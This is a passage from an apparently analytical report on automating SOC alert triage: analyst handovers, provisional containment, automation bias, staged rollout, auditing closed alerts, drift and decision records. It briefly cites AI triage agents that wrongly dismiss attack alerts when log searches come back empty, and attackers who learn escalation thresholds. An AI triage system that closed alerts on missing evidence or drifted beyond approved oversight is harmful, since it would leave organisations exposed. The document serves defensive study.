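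In L2DHF, an alert that the agent has no time to process keeps the classifiers' label, and Saketos and colleagues' system keeps the language model's answer when the queue is full. This is a bad default in incident response, though it may be acceptable for a chatbot. The software escalated the case because its own verdict was not good enough. If that verdict was "probably harmless", letting the deadline pass in effect closes the case automatically, at a threshold nobody chose.

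A better default is to treat an overdue case like one that arrives at night with nobody on duty. The playbook should usually isolate an ordinary laptop or end a user's sessions, then leave the case open for review. For a production server, it should call someone who is off duty. If no low-disruption action is available, the case should stay open and move up the queue for the next shift.

Late review is usually still worth paying for. If analysts are as fallible as the cost rule assumes, closing an alert that has a 1% chance of being an attack costs $500 on average, and escalating it costs $174. Even if overtime made the review ten times as expensive, escalating would cost $399. The advantage disappears if the attacker finishes before the review, so overtime makes more sense for slow attacks such as espionage than for ransomware.

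If analysts always take the most severe case first and have almost no spare time, they may never review the lowest-ranked cases, which could include critical alerts that the software has wrongly ranked as normal. Setting aside perhaps an hour a day for the oldest cases, whatever their rank, would ensure that analysts review a few of them.

The SOC should also report overdue cases separately in its statistics. A manager can quickly clear any backlog by closing the cases in bulk, which makes the average wait look excellent. Ganesan and colleagues measured the share of significant alerts that nobody analysed thoroughly. By that measure, bulk closure would be a failure, though the SOC would have to sample the closed cases to estimate how many were significant.

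## Handing a case to an analyst

An analyst who opens a case 20 minutes before its deadline can easily spend 10 of those minutes finding information the software had already collected. A good handover saves that time. It can also improve the decision, since a busy analyst may judge a case only on the information she is given.

### What the case should contain

Suppose software has dealt with the first minutes of the attack on the employee in Utrecht and now escalates the case. A poor handover might look like this:

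> High severity, risk score 87. Impossible travel for user jdevries from 203.0.113.45. Activity is consistent with account compromise by a sophisticated actor. Account disabled. Please investigate.

The analyst has to start almost from the beginning. She can't tell what a score of 87 means, whether the address belongs to the company's VPN, or whether the laptop is still connected now that the account is disabled. The request to "please investigate" includes no specific question or deadline. A better handover takes longer to read but leaves her much less to look up.

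| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Decision needed | Should the account stay disabled and the laptop stay isolated? |
| Deadline | 14:40, because the employee has to release supplier payments at 15:00. If nobody answers, both restrictions stay and the software calls the duty manager. |
| Reason for escalation | The evidence conflicts: the password was correct, but the device and country are new. Accounts that can release payments also need a human decision. |
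| Evidence of an attack | 14:02: the laptop ran a command pasted from a web page (process record). 14:10: sign-in from a hosting company's address that is not on the VPN list (sign-in record). 14:11: a new rule forwards all mail to an outside address (mailbox record). |
| Evidence against | The employee signed in from abroad twice in March, both times on her own laptop (sign-in history). |
| Actions taken | 14:12: disabled the account and ended its sessions. To undo, select "re-enable"; she will have to sign in again. 14:12: isolated the laptop. To undo, select "release". |
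| Not done | The forwarding rule is still active. |
| Unknown | Whether the employee made the sign-in herself, as nobody has phoned her. Whether any mail has left. Whether the address has tried other accounts; that search should finish at 14:20. |

Each record in brackets would link to the original log entry so that the analyst can check it. The forwarding rule needs its own line because it may keep running on the mail server after the software has disabled the account. An analyst who read only "account disabled" could leave the rule in place, and the attacker would keep receiving a copy of every new email. The list of unknowns matters because, if a report doesn't mention other accounts, the analyst can't tell whether the software searched them and found nothing or never searched them.

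*LLMs, You Can Evaluate It!* (2026) collected practitioners' criteria for a good SOC report, which included explicit assumptions and a clear connection between evidence and reasoning. One practitioner complained that reports often just list the addresses that communicated, so the reader has to find out again where those systems are and what they are for.

The format matters too. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI assistant in a university SOC that lays out its evidence as analysts there would by hand. The researchers later added a screenshot of each lookup. Analysts reused the assistant's output in more than 90% of their closing reports on the cases where they tried it, although this doesn't prove the reports were right. The researchers concluded that being easy to check did more for adoption than accuracy alone.

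### Provisional containment

In provisional containment, software applies a restriction that is easy to reverse, and an analyst decides whether to keep it. For example, the software might disable an account before handing over the case, leaving the analyst to decide only whether it should stay disabled. This suits cases where acting first is worthwhile but a mistake does more harm the longer it lasts.

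The analyst must then decide whether to keep the restrictions while checking the sign-in. Suppose the restrictions cost $50 an hour if the sign-in was innocent, and lifting them would cost $20,000 if it was an attack. At a 5% chance of an attack, another hour of restrictions costs 0.95 × $50 = $47.50 on average, while lifting them costs 0.05 × $20,000 = $1,000. An analyst who needs an hour to reach the employee should therefore leave the restrictions in place. Lifting them before hearing from the employee makes sense only if the chance of an attack is below 50 / 20,050, or about 0.25%.

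The analyst needs positive evidence of an innocent explanation before she lifts the restrictions. Finding no further signs of an attack is rarely enough. The best evidence usually comes from calling the employee on a number the company already has, because an attacker may be reading the employee's email.

Practitioners disagree about how much harm mistakenly locking an account does. One analyst told Thurner and colleagues that it was "not a big deal", because an administrator could unlock the account the next day, while another thought automated response was too risky altogether. A day without an account is probably tolerable for most employees but not for whoever runs the payroll. Software can sometimes restrict such people's accounts more narrowly, for example by blocking sign-ins from new devices if their own laptop shows no sign of compromise.

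Provisional containment could also bias the analyst's decision. An analyst who finds an account already disabled may assume the evidence was strong, even if the software acted on a 5% chance of compromise. The handover should therefore state how strong the evidence was when the software acted.

### How well analysts judge cases

In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) tested how well 12 full-time analysts at a SOC in German-speaking Europe judged cases. The analysts had 30 minutes to classify six real cases from their own SOC as true or false alarms, and had to explain each verdict in their own words. They had their usual tools but no AI.

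| Case | Correct verdicts (of 12) | Valid explanations (of 12) |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduled vulnerability scan (harmless) | 12 | 8 |
| Permitted traffic from developers (harmless) | 11 | 1 |
| Blocked contact with an attacker's control server (attack) | 9 | 5 |
| Windows connectivity checks (harmless) | 9 | 2 |
| Repeated WiFi transmissions (harmless) | 9 | 3 |
| Quarantined malicious script (attack) | 10 | 4 |

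The verdict was correct in 60 of 72 decisions (83%). Moosmann and colleagues report that 22 of the 72 (31%) also had a valid explanation, although their case-by-case results add up to 23. They also report that 39% of the explanations that accompanied correct verdicts were valid.

An analyst who called every case a false alarm would have scored 67%, which makes the analysts' 83% less impressive. On the two real attacks, the analysts wrongly dismissed 4 of 24 cases (17%) and left one unanswered. They also called 5 of the 48 harmless cases real (10%). The cost rule assumed lower error rates for fallible analysts, 10% and 5% respectively. With the study's rates, the range of probabilities at which a case is worth escalating would shrink from 0.28%–27% to about 0.56%–17%.

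However, the study is too small for a SOC to base its thresholds on. Security tools had already blocked both attacks, which may have made them look less urgent. One analyst explained a verdict with "action was prevented, it is OK". The right answer in the Windows case is also unclear. The paper lists the case as harmless but describes it in a footnote as a true alarm, because that machine should never have produced such traffic. If the footnote is right, accuracy falls to 75%.

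Explanations scored low partly because the standard was strict. Three reviewers looked for an understanding of the cause or something useful to another analyst, so repeating the alert's name did not count. Analysts also had only about five minutes per case, so some may have known the reason but written it badly. These factors don't easily account for the results on the developers' traffic, though. Eleven analysts recognised it as harmless but only one could explain why, and several confirmed that it had just felt normal.

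Many participants blamed missing information, but nearly all of what they wanted was in the logs or the database of the company's machines. They explained the vulnerability scan best, and in that case the database identified the scanner. A handover should therefore show what each machine is for, even if the analyst could look it up. Experience was no substitute for this information, as one participant with more than ten years in IT gave some of the weakest reasoning.

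Kersten, Beelen and colleagues (2025), in *A Field Study to Uncover and a Tool to Support the Alert*, observed what junior analysts look at before deciding on an alert. Five interns with about three months' experience at a commercial SOC each talked through 80 alerts. The researchers had replayed ten of the attacks behind these alerts into the SOC's sensors. The interns examined the affected machine's behaviour in 97% of the 400 investigations, but checked the alert's relevance in only 53%, other alerts in 48% and evidence about the attack in 58%.

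Some of these omissions were sensible. For example, when a supposedly malicious web page returned a "not found" error, the interns often dismissed the alert without checking the site's reputation. In other cases, they relied on memory. They often remarked that an alert was common, but only one of them ever looked up how often it had fired before.

The researchers then added a panel to the SIEM that listed the four kinds of evidence and retrieved some of it automatically. A year later, four new interns used it in 36 investigations of alerts from the first study. They checked relevance in every investigation and looked at other alerts in 89% of them. They took a median of 5.5 steps to investigate a real attack, compared with 8 in the first study. The panel helped less with simple alerts. One intern kept investigating the address after establishing that no connection had succeeded, which was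 enough to dismiss the alert. The experiments show that analysts use evidence more consistently when it is easy to reach, but neither measured whether the verdicts were right.

### Explanations and confidence displays

A handover can also include the software's own view of the case. Rajhans (2025), in *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces*, compared four ways of presenting it, using 12 security analysts and 12 graduate students. Each participant classified 16 simulated alerts, four with each style. One style was counterfactual, meaning that it showed what would change the recommendation, such as the source address not being on a list of known threats. The paper leaves the columns of its results unlabelled, but its text implies this order:

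| What participants saw | Accuracy | Seconds per alert | Mental workload (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence bar | 65% | 18.4 | 37.5 |
| Short written reasons | 71% | 16.7 | 42.1 |
| Counterfactual | 78% | 21.2 | 58.3 |
| Confidence bar, with reasons on request | 82% | 19.1 | 49.6 |

The combined display did significantly better than either of its parts, but not significantly better than the counterfactual. Participants read the written reasons quickly, and novices sometimes accepted them uncritically. Rajhans nevertheless recommends them as the main explanation for junior analysts, which seems backwards.

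Real cases take minutes, not 20 seconds, so the ranking may not hold in a SOC. The experiment also had no group without explanations, and Rajhans does not report how accurate the AI's recommendations were, so people might have done just as well by accepting every one. In another experiment with 24 participants, *Code-Grounded Agentic Explanations for Static Analysis Vulnerability Findings* (2026), people judging warnings about flaws in program code were right 46% of the time with one explanation design and 53% with the other. That difference could easily be chance, which is a reason for caution about redesigns in general.

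*ContextBuddy* (2025) tested an assistant that points people to the relevant features of an intrusion alert. Accuracy rose from 65.4% to 86.5%, and the average time per alert fell from 187 to 142 seconds. But only one of the 13 participants had any experience of intrusion detection. Most of the gain in accuracy came from false alarms, which no participant recognised unaided and about half recognised with help. A practising analyst would presumably recognise more of them already and gain less from the assistant. An iterative version did not improve accuracy, though participants always used it last and may have been tired.

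Chowdhury and Tanvir describe their work on errors with unequal consequences as a comparison of confidence displays, but no person saw the displays. Each simulated "interface" was a fixed threshold that software applied to the scores. They designed an experiment with 25 graduate-level students and 15 practitioners but left it for future work, so their results are not evidence of how analysts interpret confidence displays.

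Still, their concern is reasonable. An analyst who sees "8% likely to be an attack" may take it as a reason to close the case, even though 8% is nearly 30 times the threshold for closure under the cost rule with fallible analysts. Showing the threshold beside the probability would probably help, and it takes little effort to try.

### Over-reliance on the software

People who work with automation tend to accept its output too readily, which is known as automation bias. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of error. In an error of commission, the analyst follows wrong advice, for example by releasing the laptop because the software labeled the sign-in harmless. In an error of omission, she misses something the software did not flag, such as a forwarding rule that the handover left out. A thorough handover could make errors of omission more likely because it looks complete.

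Most of the experimental evidence comes from other fields. In a randomised experiment cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2,784 people checked AI-suggested labels. They corrected fewer mistakes when a correction took extra effort or when they viewed AI more favourably. Work pressure may matter too, but the evidence is less clear. A 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, summarised in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), found that people under heavy mental load were especially likely to skip their own checks. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports mixed results for time pressure, with some studies finding that people rely on automation less when they are in a hurry.

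The evidence from SOCs is mostly what practitioners say in interviews. Almost all of those Thurner and colleagues interviewed rated over-reliance as the most serious risk of language models, and a few admitted that they did not always check the output. One manager said that when the tool works, people skip one review and then the next, until the model is making decisions without anyone having agreed to it. Interviewees also mentioned fatigue, fluent explanations of wrong answers, and feeling less accountable for a shared decision. Some thought that only experts could reliably spot a model's mistakes, which is a problem if, as others thought, junior staff benefit most from using one.

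Analysts see the software's suggestions mainly on the hardest cases, where they are less accurate than the software is overall. Suppose it resolves 800 of 1,000 daily alerts with 99% accuracy and escalates the other 200 with suggestions that are right only 70% of the time. Its overall accuracy is about 93%, and an analyst who trusts its suggestions because of that figure will accept 60 wrong ones a day.

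The simplest way to reduce an analyst's over-reliance on a suggested verdict is to hide it until she has recorded her own. *Trusting the Tool* cites research in which people relied less on AI when they had to decide before seeing its recommendation. That research was not about SOCs, but the method should suit escalated cases, where little is lost by hiding the suggestion because it is weak. The analyst should still see the evidence and any completed actions, since she needs them to decide.

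Some research also supports making evidence easy to check. *Trusting the Tool* summarises findings that explanations can increase over-reliance, but reduce it when checking the answer is easier than solving the problem alone. This favours short explanations with links to the original records over long, persuasive ones. The labelling experiment suggests that disagreeing should also take no more effort than agreeing. Elastic's one-click button for accepting the AI's verdict would be safer beside a one-click button for rejecting it.

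Most of Thurner and colleagues' interviewees wanted models to err on the side of false alarms and leave the final check to people. This would make the model less likely to dismiss a real attack, but it would also send analysts more harmless cases. After seeing many of these, analysts could stop checking alerts, as may have happened at Target.

A SOC could also require analysts to give a one-sentence reason for each verdict, citing at least one record. Moosmann and colleagues' results suggest that many analysts would find this hard at first. The requirement would be especially useful where software stores verdicts and applies them to later alerts, as L2DHF does, because a correct verdict based on a feeling doesn't show which other alerts it should cover.

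### Loss of skill

Analysts may also become worse at the work they still do, because automation takes over the routine tasks through which people learn a job and leaves them the unusual ones that demand the most skill. Bainbridge made this argument in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), and *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) lists it among the reasons why a human in the loop may not rescue a faulty system.

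Kersten and colleagues' first experiment shows how this could happen in a SOC. In 22% of investigations, the interns drew on their memory of earlier alerts, for example recognising a password-guessing attempt as something that "happens quite often". Within three months they had learned what was normal, presumably by repeatedly closing the same harmless alerts. If software had closed those alerts, the next interns would have had far less to remember and needed the alert's history in every handover.

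Nobody in these studies measured a decline in skill. One analyst in Thurner and colleagues' interviews expected it to get "exponentially worse over time", and asked how many people could still read a conventional map. Others had used language models to build skills, and a security chief reported that an AI training assistant had made onboarding much faster in an office with high staff turnover. But faster onboarding does not guarantee that people learn more. *Trusting the Tool* cites research on office work in which people with fluent AI assistance felt they understood a great deal when they had learned the least.

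Practice is the obvious remedy, and Moosmann and colleagues recommend regular exercises like their own, in which analysts classify past cases and explain their verdicts. A SOC could also replay old attacks into its sensors, as Kersten and colleagues did, and discuss any that analysts missed. These exercises would give the team a rough estimate of its miss rate, which is an input to the cost rule. They are sensible, but neither study tested whether they preserve skill.

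Warning analysts about automation bias may also help, though the evidence is thin. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), West Point cadets followed wrong AI advice on easy identification tasks an estimated 8.3% of the time, compared with 18.2% for the general public. The difference could come from training or from the kind of person who enters a military academy.

Junior analysts also need ordinary harmless cases, or they will not learn what normal activity looks like. If software settles 840 of 1,000 alerts a day, giving analysts 2% of the settled alerts would add about 17 cases, which would take a little over four hours at 15 minutes each. The team in the earlier staffing example has eight spare hours a day at that escalation rate. Because these alerts are already settled, analysts can review them in quiet periods without delaying anything urgent. If they do so without seeing the software's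 verdict, they will sometimes find an attack that it closed by mistake.

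## Introducing automation in stages and auditing it

When analysts review settled alerts for practice, they also audit the software. A SOC needs this kind of evidence before it lets software settle any alerts, and it should hand over more work only as the evidence grows.

### From replay to unattended action

The table gives a cautious order for introducing automation. Its figures are starting points, and a team with more to lose could tighten them. Ndichu and colleagues describe the 2% limit on missed attacks as typical for systems in live use.

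| Stage | What the software does | Move on when | Step back when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | Judges past cases with known outcomes | It misses under 2% of attacks in the newest cases and beats a simple rule | It fails either test, and the team redesigns it |
| Shadow mode | Judges live alerts, with no effect | A full month of live results matches the replay | It misses clearly more attacks than in the replay |
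| Approval of each action | Proposes closures or containment for an analyst to accept or reject | Analysts reject almost no proposals for one alert type, but do reject planted mistakes | Rejections rise, or analysts accept planted mistakes |
| One alert type | Settles that type alone | A random audit finds few enough attacks among the closed alerts | The audit finds too many, or one missed attack does serious harm |
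| Extension | Takes on more types, one at a time | Each new type has passed the earlier stages | A type fails, or a change affects all of them |

In a replay, the software should have only the information that existed when each alert arrived. It is easy to leave in later findings by mistake. The record of the Utrecht case, for example, now includes the analyst's finding that an infostealer took the password, and software that can read that note will classify the alert correctly. When Turcotte and colleagues tested their system, AACT, on simulated alerts, they withheld each verdict for between 1 and 16 minutes, a range that covers most triage times at their company, Sophos. Ndichu and colleagues recommend training on older alerts and testing on newer ones, and cite research showing that mixing the two makes results look too good.

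Testing software that looks up its own evidence requires replaying the logs as well as the alerts. In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) fed four days of logs from one of the simulated AIT networks through a working SIEM. AI agents then investigated 1,247 of the resulting alerts, 225 of which came from attacks. Five common agent designs, all using the same language model, missed 40% to 70% of the attack alerts. The researchers' own design, in which separate agents propose, challenge and judge each verdict, missed 3.1%.

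That is a large improvement, but simply escalating every alert from two web-server detection rules would have done slightly better. Those two rules produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and none of the harmless ones, so this approach would have missed only 2.2% of the attack alerts. A replay should always include a comparison with a simple rule like this, because a good score may only mean that the test was easy.

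Shadow mode, which Microsoft calls audit mode, repeats the test on live alerts. These include late logs, failed lookups and new kinds of alert that may be missing from a tidy archive. Analysts should work as usual without seeing the software's verdicts, so that their own remain an independent check. A month is a sensible minimum because it includes a payroll run and a round of software updates.

Once analysts start approving proposals, the team should track how often they agree with the automation's verdicts separately from how often they reuse its text. In the university SOC that Banstola and colleagues studied, analysts reused the AI assistant's text in most of their reports but agreed with its verdict in only 67% of 108 tickets. In most of the disagreements, the assistant called an alert uncertain and the analyst closed it as benign, often because the analyst knew that students on that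 network commonly set up the kind of tunnel that had raised the alert. The assistant gave a benign verdict in 38 tickets, and the published counts imply that analysts upheld all of them. This is encouraging for automatic closure, but the sample is small, and the researchers warn that the analysts were not independent judges of accuracy because they had seen the assistant's reasoning.

A low rejection rate doesn't show that the software's proposals are sound if analysts approve everything. The team can check for this by planting a few proposals it knows to be wrong, such as one to close an alert copied from a confirmed break-in last year. If analysts approve these, their review no longer catches the software's mistakes, and the software should go back to shadow mode.

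The software's permissions should match its stage of introduction. Banstola and colleagues' assistant could only read from the SOC's systems, so a failed run wasted an investigation but didn't change those systems. Two researchers working as analysts first used it on their own tickets, then offered it to analysts with at least six months' experience.

The first alert type to automate should be common and well understood, and mistakes in handling it should do little harm. Six government cyber security agencies similarly advise introducing AI agents incrementally and using them mainly for low-risk tasks, according to Digital Watch's *Agentic AI risks outlined in joint cyber agency guidance*. Vendors give similar advice. The roadmap in Abnormal AI's *Autonomous SOC* (2026) moves from shadow mode to human-approved actions and then to autonomous response, and it requires a rollback plan.

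### AACT at Sophos

Ndichu and colleagues found evidence from real SOC data or live operation in only 9 of the 87 core studies in their survey. Turcotte and colleagues' report on AACT is one of the more detailed accounts of automatic closure in a working SOC. They built the system for their own company, Sophos, which monitors many customers' networks, and evaluated it themselves.

AACT predicts whether an analyst would place an alert in an investigation. It relies mainly on what analysts recently did with alerts of the same type or involving the same user, machine or address. Suppose the strange sign-in in Utrecht had reached Sophos. AACT would calculate the share of this customer's alerts of that type that analysts had investigated over the past day, week and month, and the same shares across all customers. It would also calculate a share for each user, machine and address in the alert,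 and keep the highest. If analysts had investigated only 2% of such sign-ins at the company but three of the four alerts involving this address since yesterday, the address's share would raise the score.

Other features measure how often analysts labelled similar alerts malicious, how long ago this type of alert last appeared, and how late in a typical attack the behaviour occurs. A gradient boosting classifier, which adds up the results of many small decision trees, uses all the features to estimate the probability that an analyst would investigate the alert. AACT closes the alert if the probability is below a threshold and otherwise sends it to the analysts with its score.

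Sophos chooses the threshold based on the false negative rate it will accept. In offline tests on alerts the live system had left open, one threshold closed 34% of them but wrongly closed 1.5% of those that analysts had investigated.

AACT can respond to a new threat within minutes without retraining because its features describe how analysts have treated an address, rather than the address itself. Unfamiliar alerts are a weak point because AACT sets the investigation rate to zero if analysts have not dealt with a type of alert or a user during the period, the same as if they had dismissed every case. The classifier can use the time since the last such alert to tell these situations apart, but a fixed rule that escalates unfamiliar alerts would be safer.

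Sophos sends analysts a random sample of the alerts that AACT would otherwise close, spread across alert types, so that its mistakes can be detected. The analysts' verdicts provide an estimate of the error rate and new training examples. Turcotte and colleagues exclude the alerts that AACT did close from training, so that it does not learn from its own decisions. In one six-month dataset, this removed 728,834 of 1,202,868 alerts, or 61%. Without the sample, AACT would have had hardly any recent examples of the harmless alerts it closes most often.

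Over six months of live use, AACT processed about 3.1 million alerts and reduced the number shown to analysts by 61%. Turcotte and colleagues estimated a false negative rate of 1.36% from a sample, which they say amounts to less than one wrongly closed alert per customer per week. All but two of the wrongly closed alerts came from security events that also produced alerts AACT correctly escalated. AACT missed the other two events because analysts had mislabeled alerts.

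Two is probably a minimum, because Sophos could trace only the wrongly closed alerts it knew about. The false negative rate measures agreement with analysts, so it excludes any attack they would also have dismissed. Still, the result suggests that far fewer attacks than alerts go unnoticed, because an intruder usually sets off more than one alert. This helps least when an attack is over after its first step.

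### Two ways to count a missed attack

The false negative rate and the false omission rate both measure how many real attacks the software closes, the first as a share of all real attacks and the second as a share of all closed alerts. Suppose 100 of 10,000 alerts are real attacks, and the software closes 6,100 alerts, including 2 of the real ones. The false negative rate is 2 in 100, or 2%. The false omission rate is 2 in 6,100, or about 0.033%.

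A useless system can have a low false omission rate. If the software picked its 6,100 closures at random, about 61 would be real attacks. The false omission rate would be only 1%, so a vendor could truthfully advertise that 99% of closures were correct, even though the software missed 61% of attacks. The false negative rate is therefore the better measure for comparing products. The team needs the false omission rate, which is the risk that a closed alert is a real attack, to decide whether closing alerts is cheaper than reviewing them.

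Turcotte and colleagues give only the false negative rate for live use, but their six-month dataset allows a rough estimate of the share of closures that were wrong. Analysts investigated about 13% of all alerts in that dataset. At that rate, 3.1 million alerts would include some 417,000 worth investigating, and AACT would have wrongly closed about 5,700 of them, or about 0.3% of its 1.9 million closures.

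### How many closed alerts to check

A team can estimate the false omission rate by having analysts review a random sample of closed alerts. If they find no attacks, the true rate could still be above zero. Let p be the false omission rate and n the number of alerts checked. The chance that every one of them is harmless is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

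(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

For small p, the left side is close to e^(−np), and e^(−3) is about 0.05, so the upper bound is about 3/n. To show that fewer than 0.1% of closed alerts are attacks, a team needs about 3 / 0.001 = 3,000 reviews that find no attacks. This takes 50 days at 60 reviews a day, and would take nearly six months at the 17 practice reviews a day suggested for junior analysts.

A limit of 0.1% is reasonable at the prices in the cost rule, though not especially strict. Each closure would then carry $50 of expected damage from missed attacks, compared with about $130 for a review by a fallible analyst and $25 for one by a perfect analyst. The software could pass the audit while missing about 6 attacks among the 6,100 closures in the example, a false negative rate of 6%. Confirming the actual rate of 0.033% would take more than 9,000 reviews that find no missed attacks.

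Even good software will often have a miss in its sample. If its true miss rate is 0.033%, there is a 63% chance of at least one miss in 3,000 reviews. The team should decide in advance how to respond to a miss, because stopping as soon as the figures look good would make the upper bound unreliable. With one miss, the bound becomes about 4.7/n, so the team can still show a rate below 0.1% by extending the sample to about 4,700 reviews with no further misses.

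The calculation assumes that reviewers recognise every attack. The analysts in Moosmann and colleagues' small study dismissed 17% of real cases. If reviewers did the same, the audit would need about 3,600 clean reviews. Reviewers should judge each alert without seeing the software's verdict, and a second analyst could check some of the alerts they mark as harmless.

Shadow mode can make collecting the sample much faster. If a team's analysts still examine every alert, they already review everything the software would have closed. At 840 such alerts a day, the team has its sample of 3,000 in four days. Few teams manage to examine every alert, but those that do should collect the sample before they switch on automatic closure.

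Containment is easier to audit because an employee whose laptop is wrongly isolated will usually phone the help desk, and there are few enough containments for analysts to review them all.

A single random sample can also include too few alerts of a rare but dangerous type. Suppose 98% of closed alerts are failed sign-ins and 2% are changes to administrators' rights in a cloud service. A random sample of 3,000 would contain only about 60 of the cloud alerts. Even if all 60 were harmless, up to 5% of closed cloud alerts could be attacks. This bound depends on how many alerts of that type analysts check, so they need to review as many alerts of a rare type as of a common one, which means reviewing a much larger share of the rare type.

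If the team instead checks 1,500 alerts of each type and finds no misses, it can put an upper bound of 0.2% on the miss rate for each. But before combining the results, it has to weight them by each type's share of closures. Suppose reviewers find 15 attacks among the 1,500 cloud alerts and none among the sign-ins. The miss rate in the sample is 0.5%, but cloud alerts make up only 2% of closures and 1% of them were misses, so the rate among all closures is 2% × 1% = 0.02%. Sophos also gives each alert type an equal share of its sample, and Turcotte and colleagues mention no weighting. Their 1.36% may therefore be closer to the average of the rates for each alert type than to the rate across all alerts.

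Some alert types are too rare to audit this way. If the software closes five alerts of one type a day, analysts would need 600 days to complete 3,000 reviews, even if they checked every alert. Handling all five by hand, at 15 minutes each, takes 75 minutes a day, so the team might as well leave them to analysts.

### Drift, feedback loops and new models

An audit's findings apply to the period in which the team took the sample. Conditions later change, which is known as drift, as the company adopts new software or hires staff and as attackers change their methods. The Australian Cyber Security Centre warns that platforms for monitoring and automated response are not "set and forget" tools.

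Drift often shows first in the software's output, for example as a sudden change in the share of alerts it closes or in the spread of its scores. Ndichu and colleagues list several automatic detectors for such changes. One of them, ADWIN, keeps a window of recent results and discards the older part when its average differs from the newer part's by more than chance would explain. Such detectors can respond quickly because they don't need verdicts from analysts. However, they can't detect a new attack that gets the same scores as harmless activity, which only reviews of closed alerts can find.

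Large errors show up quickly in those reviews. When the error rate in CrowdStrike's test rose from a planned 2% to 9.2% within a week, 60 daily reviews would have found five or six mistakes a day instead of about one. A rise from 0.033% to 0.15% is just as large in proportion, but it would produce only about one miss every 11 days. The remedy for drift is to return the affected alert type to approval, then retrain or recalibrate on recent verdicts. (Conformal thresholds need the same fresh verdicts.)

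A log source that stops working is harder to notice because, as the Australian Cyber Security Centre notes, teams may take a query that returns no report to mean there was nothing to report. AI agents can make the same mistake. When the agents that Tsegai and colleagues tested searched for surrounding activity and found no records, four of the five designs dismissed at least 88% of the attack alerts. A broken connection could therefore cause software to close more alerts just when it has less evidence. Signs of a broken connection are a fall in the volume of logs from one source and perhaps a rise in closed alerts. The software should stop closing alerts that depend on that source until it is working again.

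Exclusions are another slow form of drift. When a detection rule produces too many false alarms, someone usually adds an exception to it. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (Dhananjeyan and Kumaran, 2026) traced nine years of changes to SigmaHQ, a public collection of detection rules. Maintainers added exclusions 1,642 times and withdrew them only 304 times. An estimated 86.7% were still in force after three years, and exclusions were removed no sooner from rules that were the only ones covering an attack technique. One rule about deleted system tasks ignores machine accounts because upgrades of Microsoft's antivirus software kept setting it off. An exclusion like this solves an immediate problem, but someone has to find out whether the original reason still applies before removing it.

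These figures come from a shared collection, and an individual SOC may be tidier. But an audit of closed alerts cannot find a bad exclusion, because the excluded activity never raises an alert. Each exclusion should have an owner and an expiry date. Before renewing an exclusion, the owner can run the rule without it for a day and review the resulting alerts.

Feedback loops arise when the software's decisions shape the evidence it later learns from. Sophos breaks the most direct loop by leaving AACT's own closures out of training, but analysts' mistakes can still spread. Suppose analysts handle 1,000 alerts of one type a month. One wrong "harmless" label changes the recorded share of harmless alerts by 0.1 percentage points. If AACT closes 990 of those alerts, leaving analysts 10, the same mistake changes the share by 10 points. Each analyst label therefore has more influence as AACT closes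 more alerts. Wrong labels caused both of the missed events at Sophos.

The sign of a feedback loop is a closure rate for one type that keeps rising although nothing in the company has changed, or blind reviewers who disagree with the stored labels. Turcotte and colleagues plan to give more weight to experienced analysts and to verdicts on which several analysts agree. Until a system can do that, a second analyst should check the labels in the audit sample, since the software relies on them so heavily. (An attacker might also try to corrupt labels deliberately.)

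A change to the underlying model can invalidate earlier audit results, and a team may not know about the change if the vendor updates the model remotely. Signs of a change include an abrupt shift in closures, or different verdicts on a fixed set of old cases that the team reruns every day. The team should keep the old version in use while it tests the new one in replay and shadow mode, and restart the count of clean reviews after the switch. If the vendor does not let customers stay on the old version, automatic closures should at least require an analyst's approval again.

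The same applies to changes in instructions and workflow. Tsegai and colleagues' five designs used the same language model and had access to the same evidence, but their false negative rates differed by 30 percentage points. Banstola and colleagues changed both the model and its standing instructions during their study, and they caution that their results do not describe a single, fixed system.

### Reconstructing an automatic decision

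Months after an alert was closed, an investigator may need to know why. The alert and the verdict are not enough to answer that.

| What to record | Why |
|---|---|
| The alert as it arrived and the original log entries behind it | Later processing can damage or remove details |
| Every search, with its time and result, including failures | An investigator must be able to tell an empty result from a search that never ran |
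| The values the model received | AACT's counts of recent verdicts keep changing, so nobody could recalculate them reliably later |
| The score, the threshold and the main reasons for the score | They show how close the decision was |
| The versions of the model, its instructions, the playbook and any exclusions | The team can then rerun the case under the same conditions |
| Each command sent to another tool, and the tool's reply | A playbook may have ordered an isolation that never happened |
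| Later reviews and reversals, with names and times | They correct the label and show who approved what |

Banstola and colleagues' assistant stored most of this, including every tool's raw response and the instructions and model used for each run, so the researchers could compare what it proposed with what the analyst filed. A language model's full output is worth storing even if the team keeps the exact version of the model, because a second run may give a different answer.

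Nobody should be able to edit these records afterwards. Tsegai and colleagues' system records its evidence and the challenges to each verdict in an append-only ledger, where agents can add entries but not change old ones. Ndichu and colleagues also recommend audit logs that can't be altered, and decision records that an investigator can read without specialist help.

A SOC that closes alerts automatically should also keep the evidence behind each closure for at least a year, whatever kind of log it came from. For organisations new to detection, the Australian Cyber Security Centre suggests keeping security and administrative logs for at least a year, and informational logs that give context for 90 days. Ninety days is too short for slow attacks. Mandiant's median espionage case went unnoticed for 122 days, so the context for the first alert would have been deleted before the attack was discovered.

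The team can test its records each month by picking an old closed alert and asking an analyst who wasn't involved to explain why it was closed. If she can't, the team should fix the logging before automating another alert type.

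## Preventing attackers from exploiting the division of work

An audit of closed alerts measures how well the software handled past attacks, but the next attacker may adapt to how the software works. Triage in medicine or industry rarely has this problem, because tumours and worn bearings do not change in response to the methods used to detect them. An intruder can study the target's security product or notice which activity gets a reaction. Some cases in the queue therefore come from attackers who may know the escalation criterion.

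Attackers who adapt to the thresholds make the probabilities behind them unreliable. Suppose 1 in 2,000 alerts with a certain score has been a real attack, so the software closes all alerts with that score. If attackers learn how to get that score, a larger share of those alerts will be real attacks, but the software will still close them. Keeping the thresholds secret helps only a little, because many of a vendor's customers use the default settings and former employees remember the rules. Ndichu and colleagues list resistance to deliberate manipulation among the persistent gaps in research on alert screening.

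| What the attacker does | Possible sign | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|
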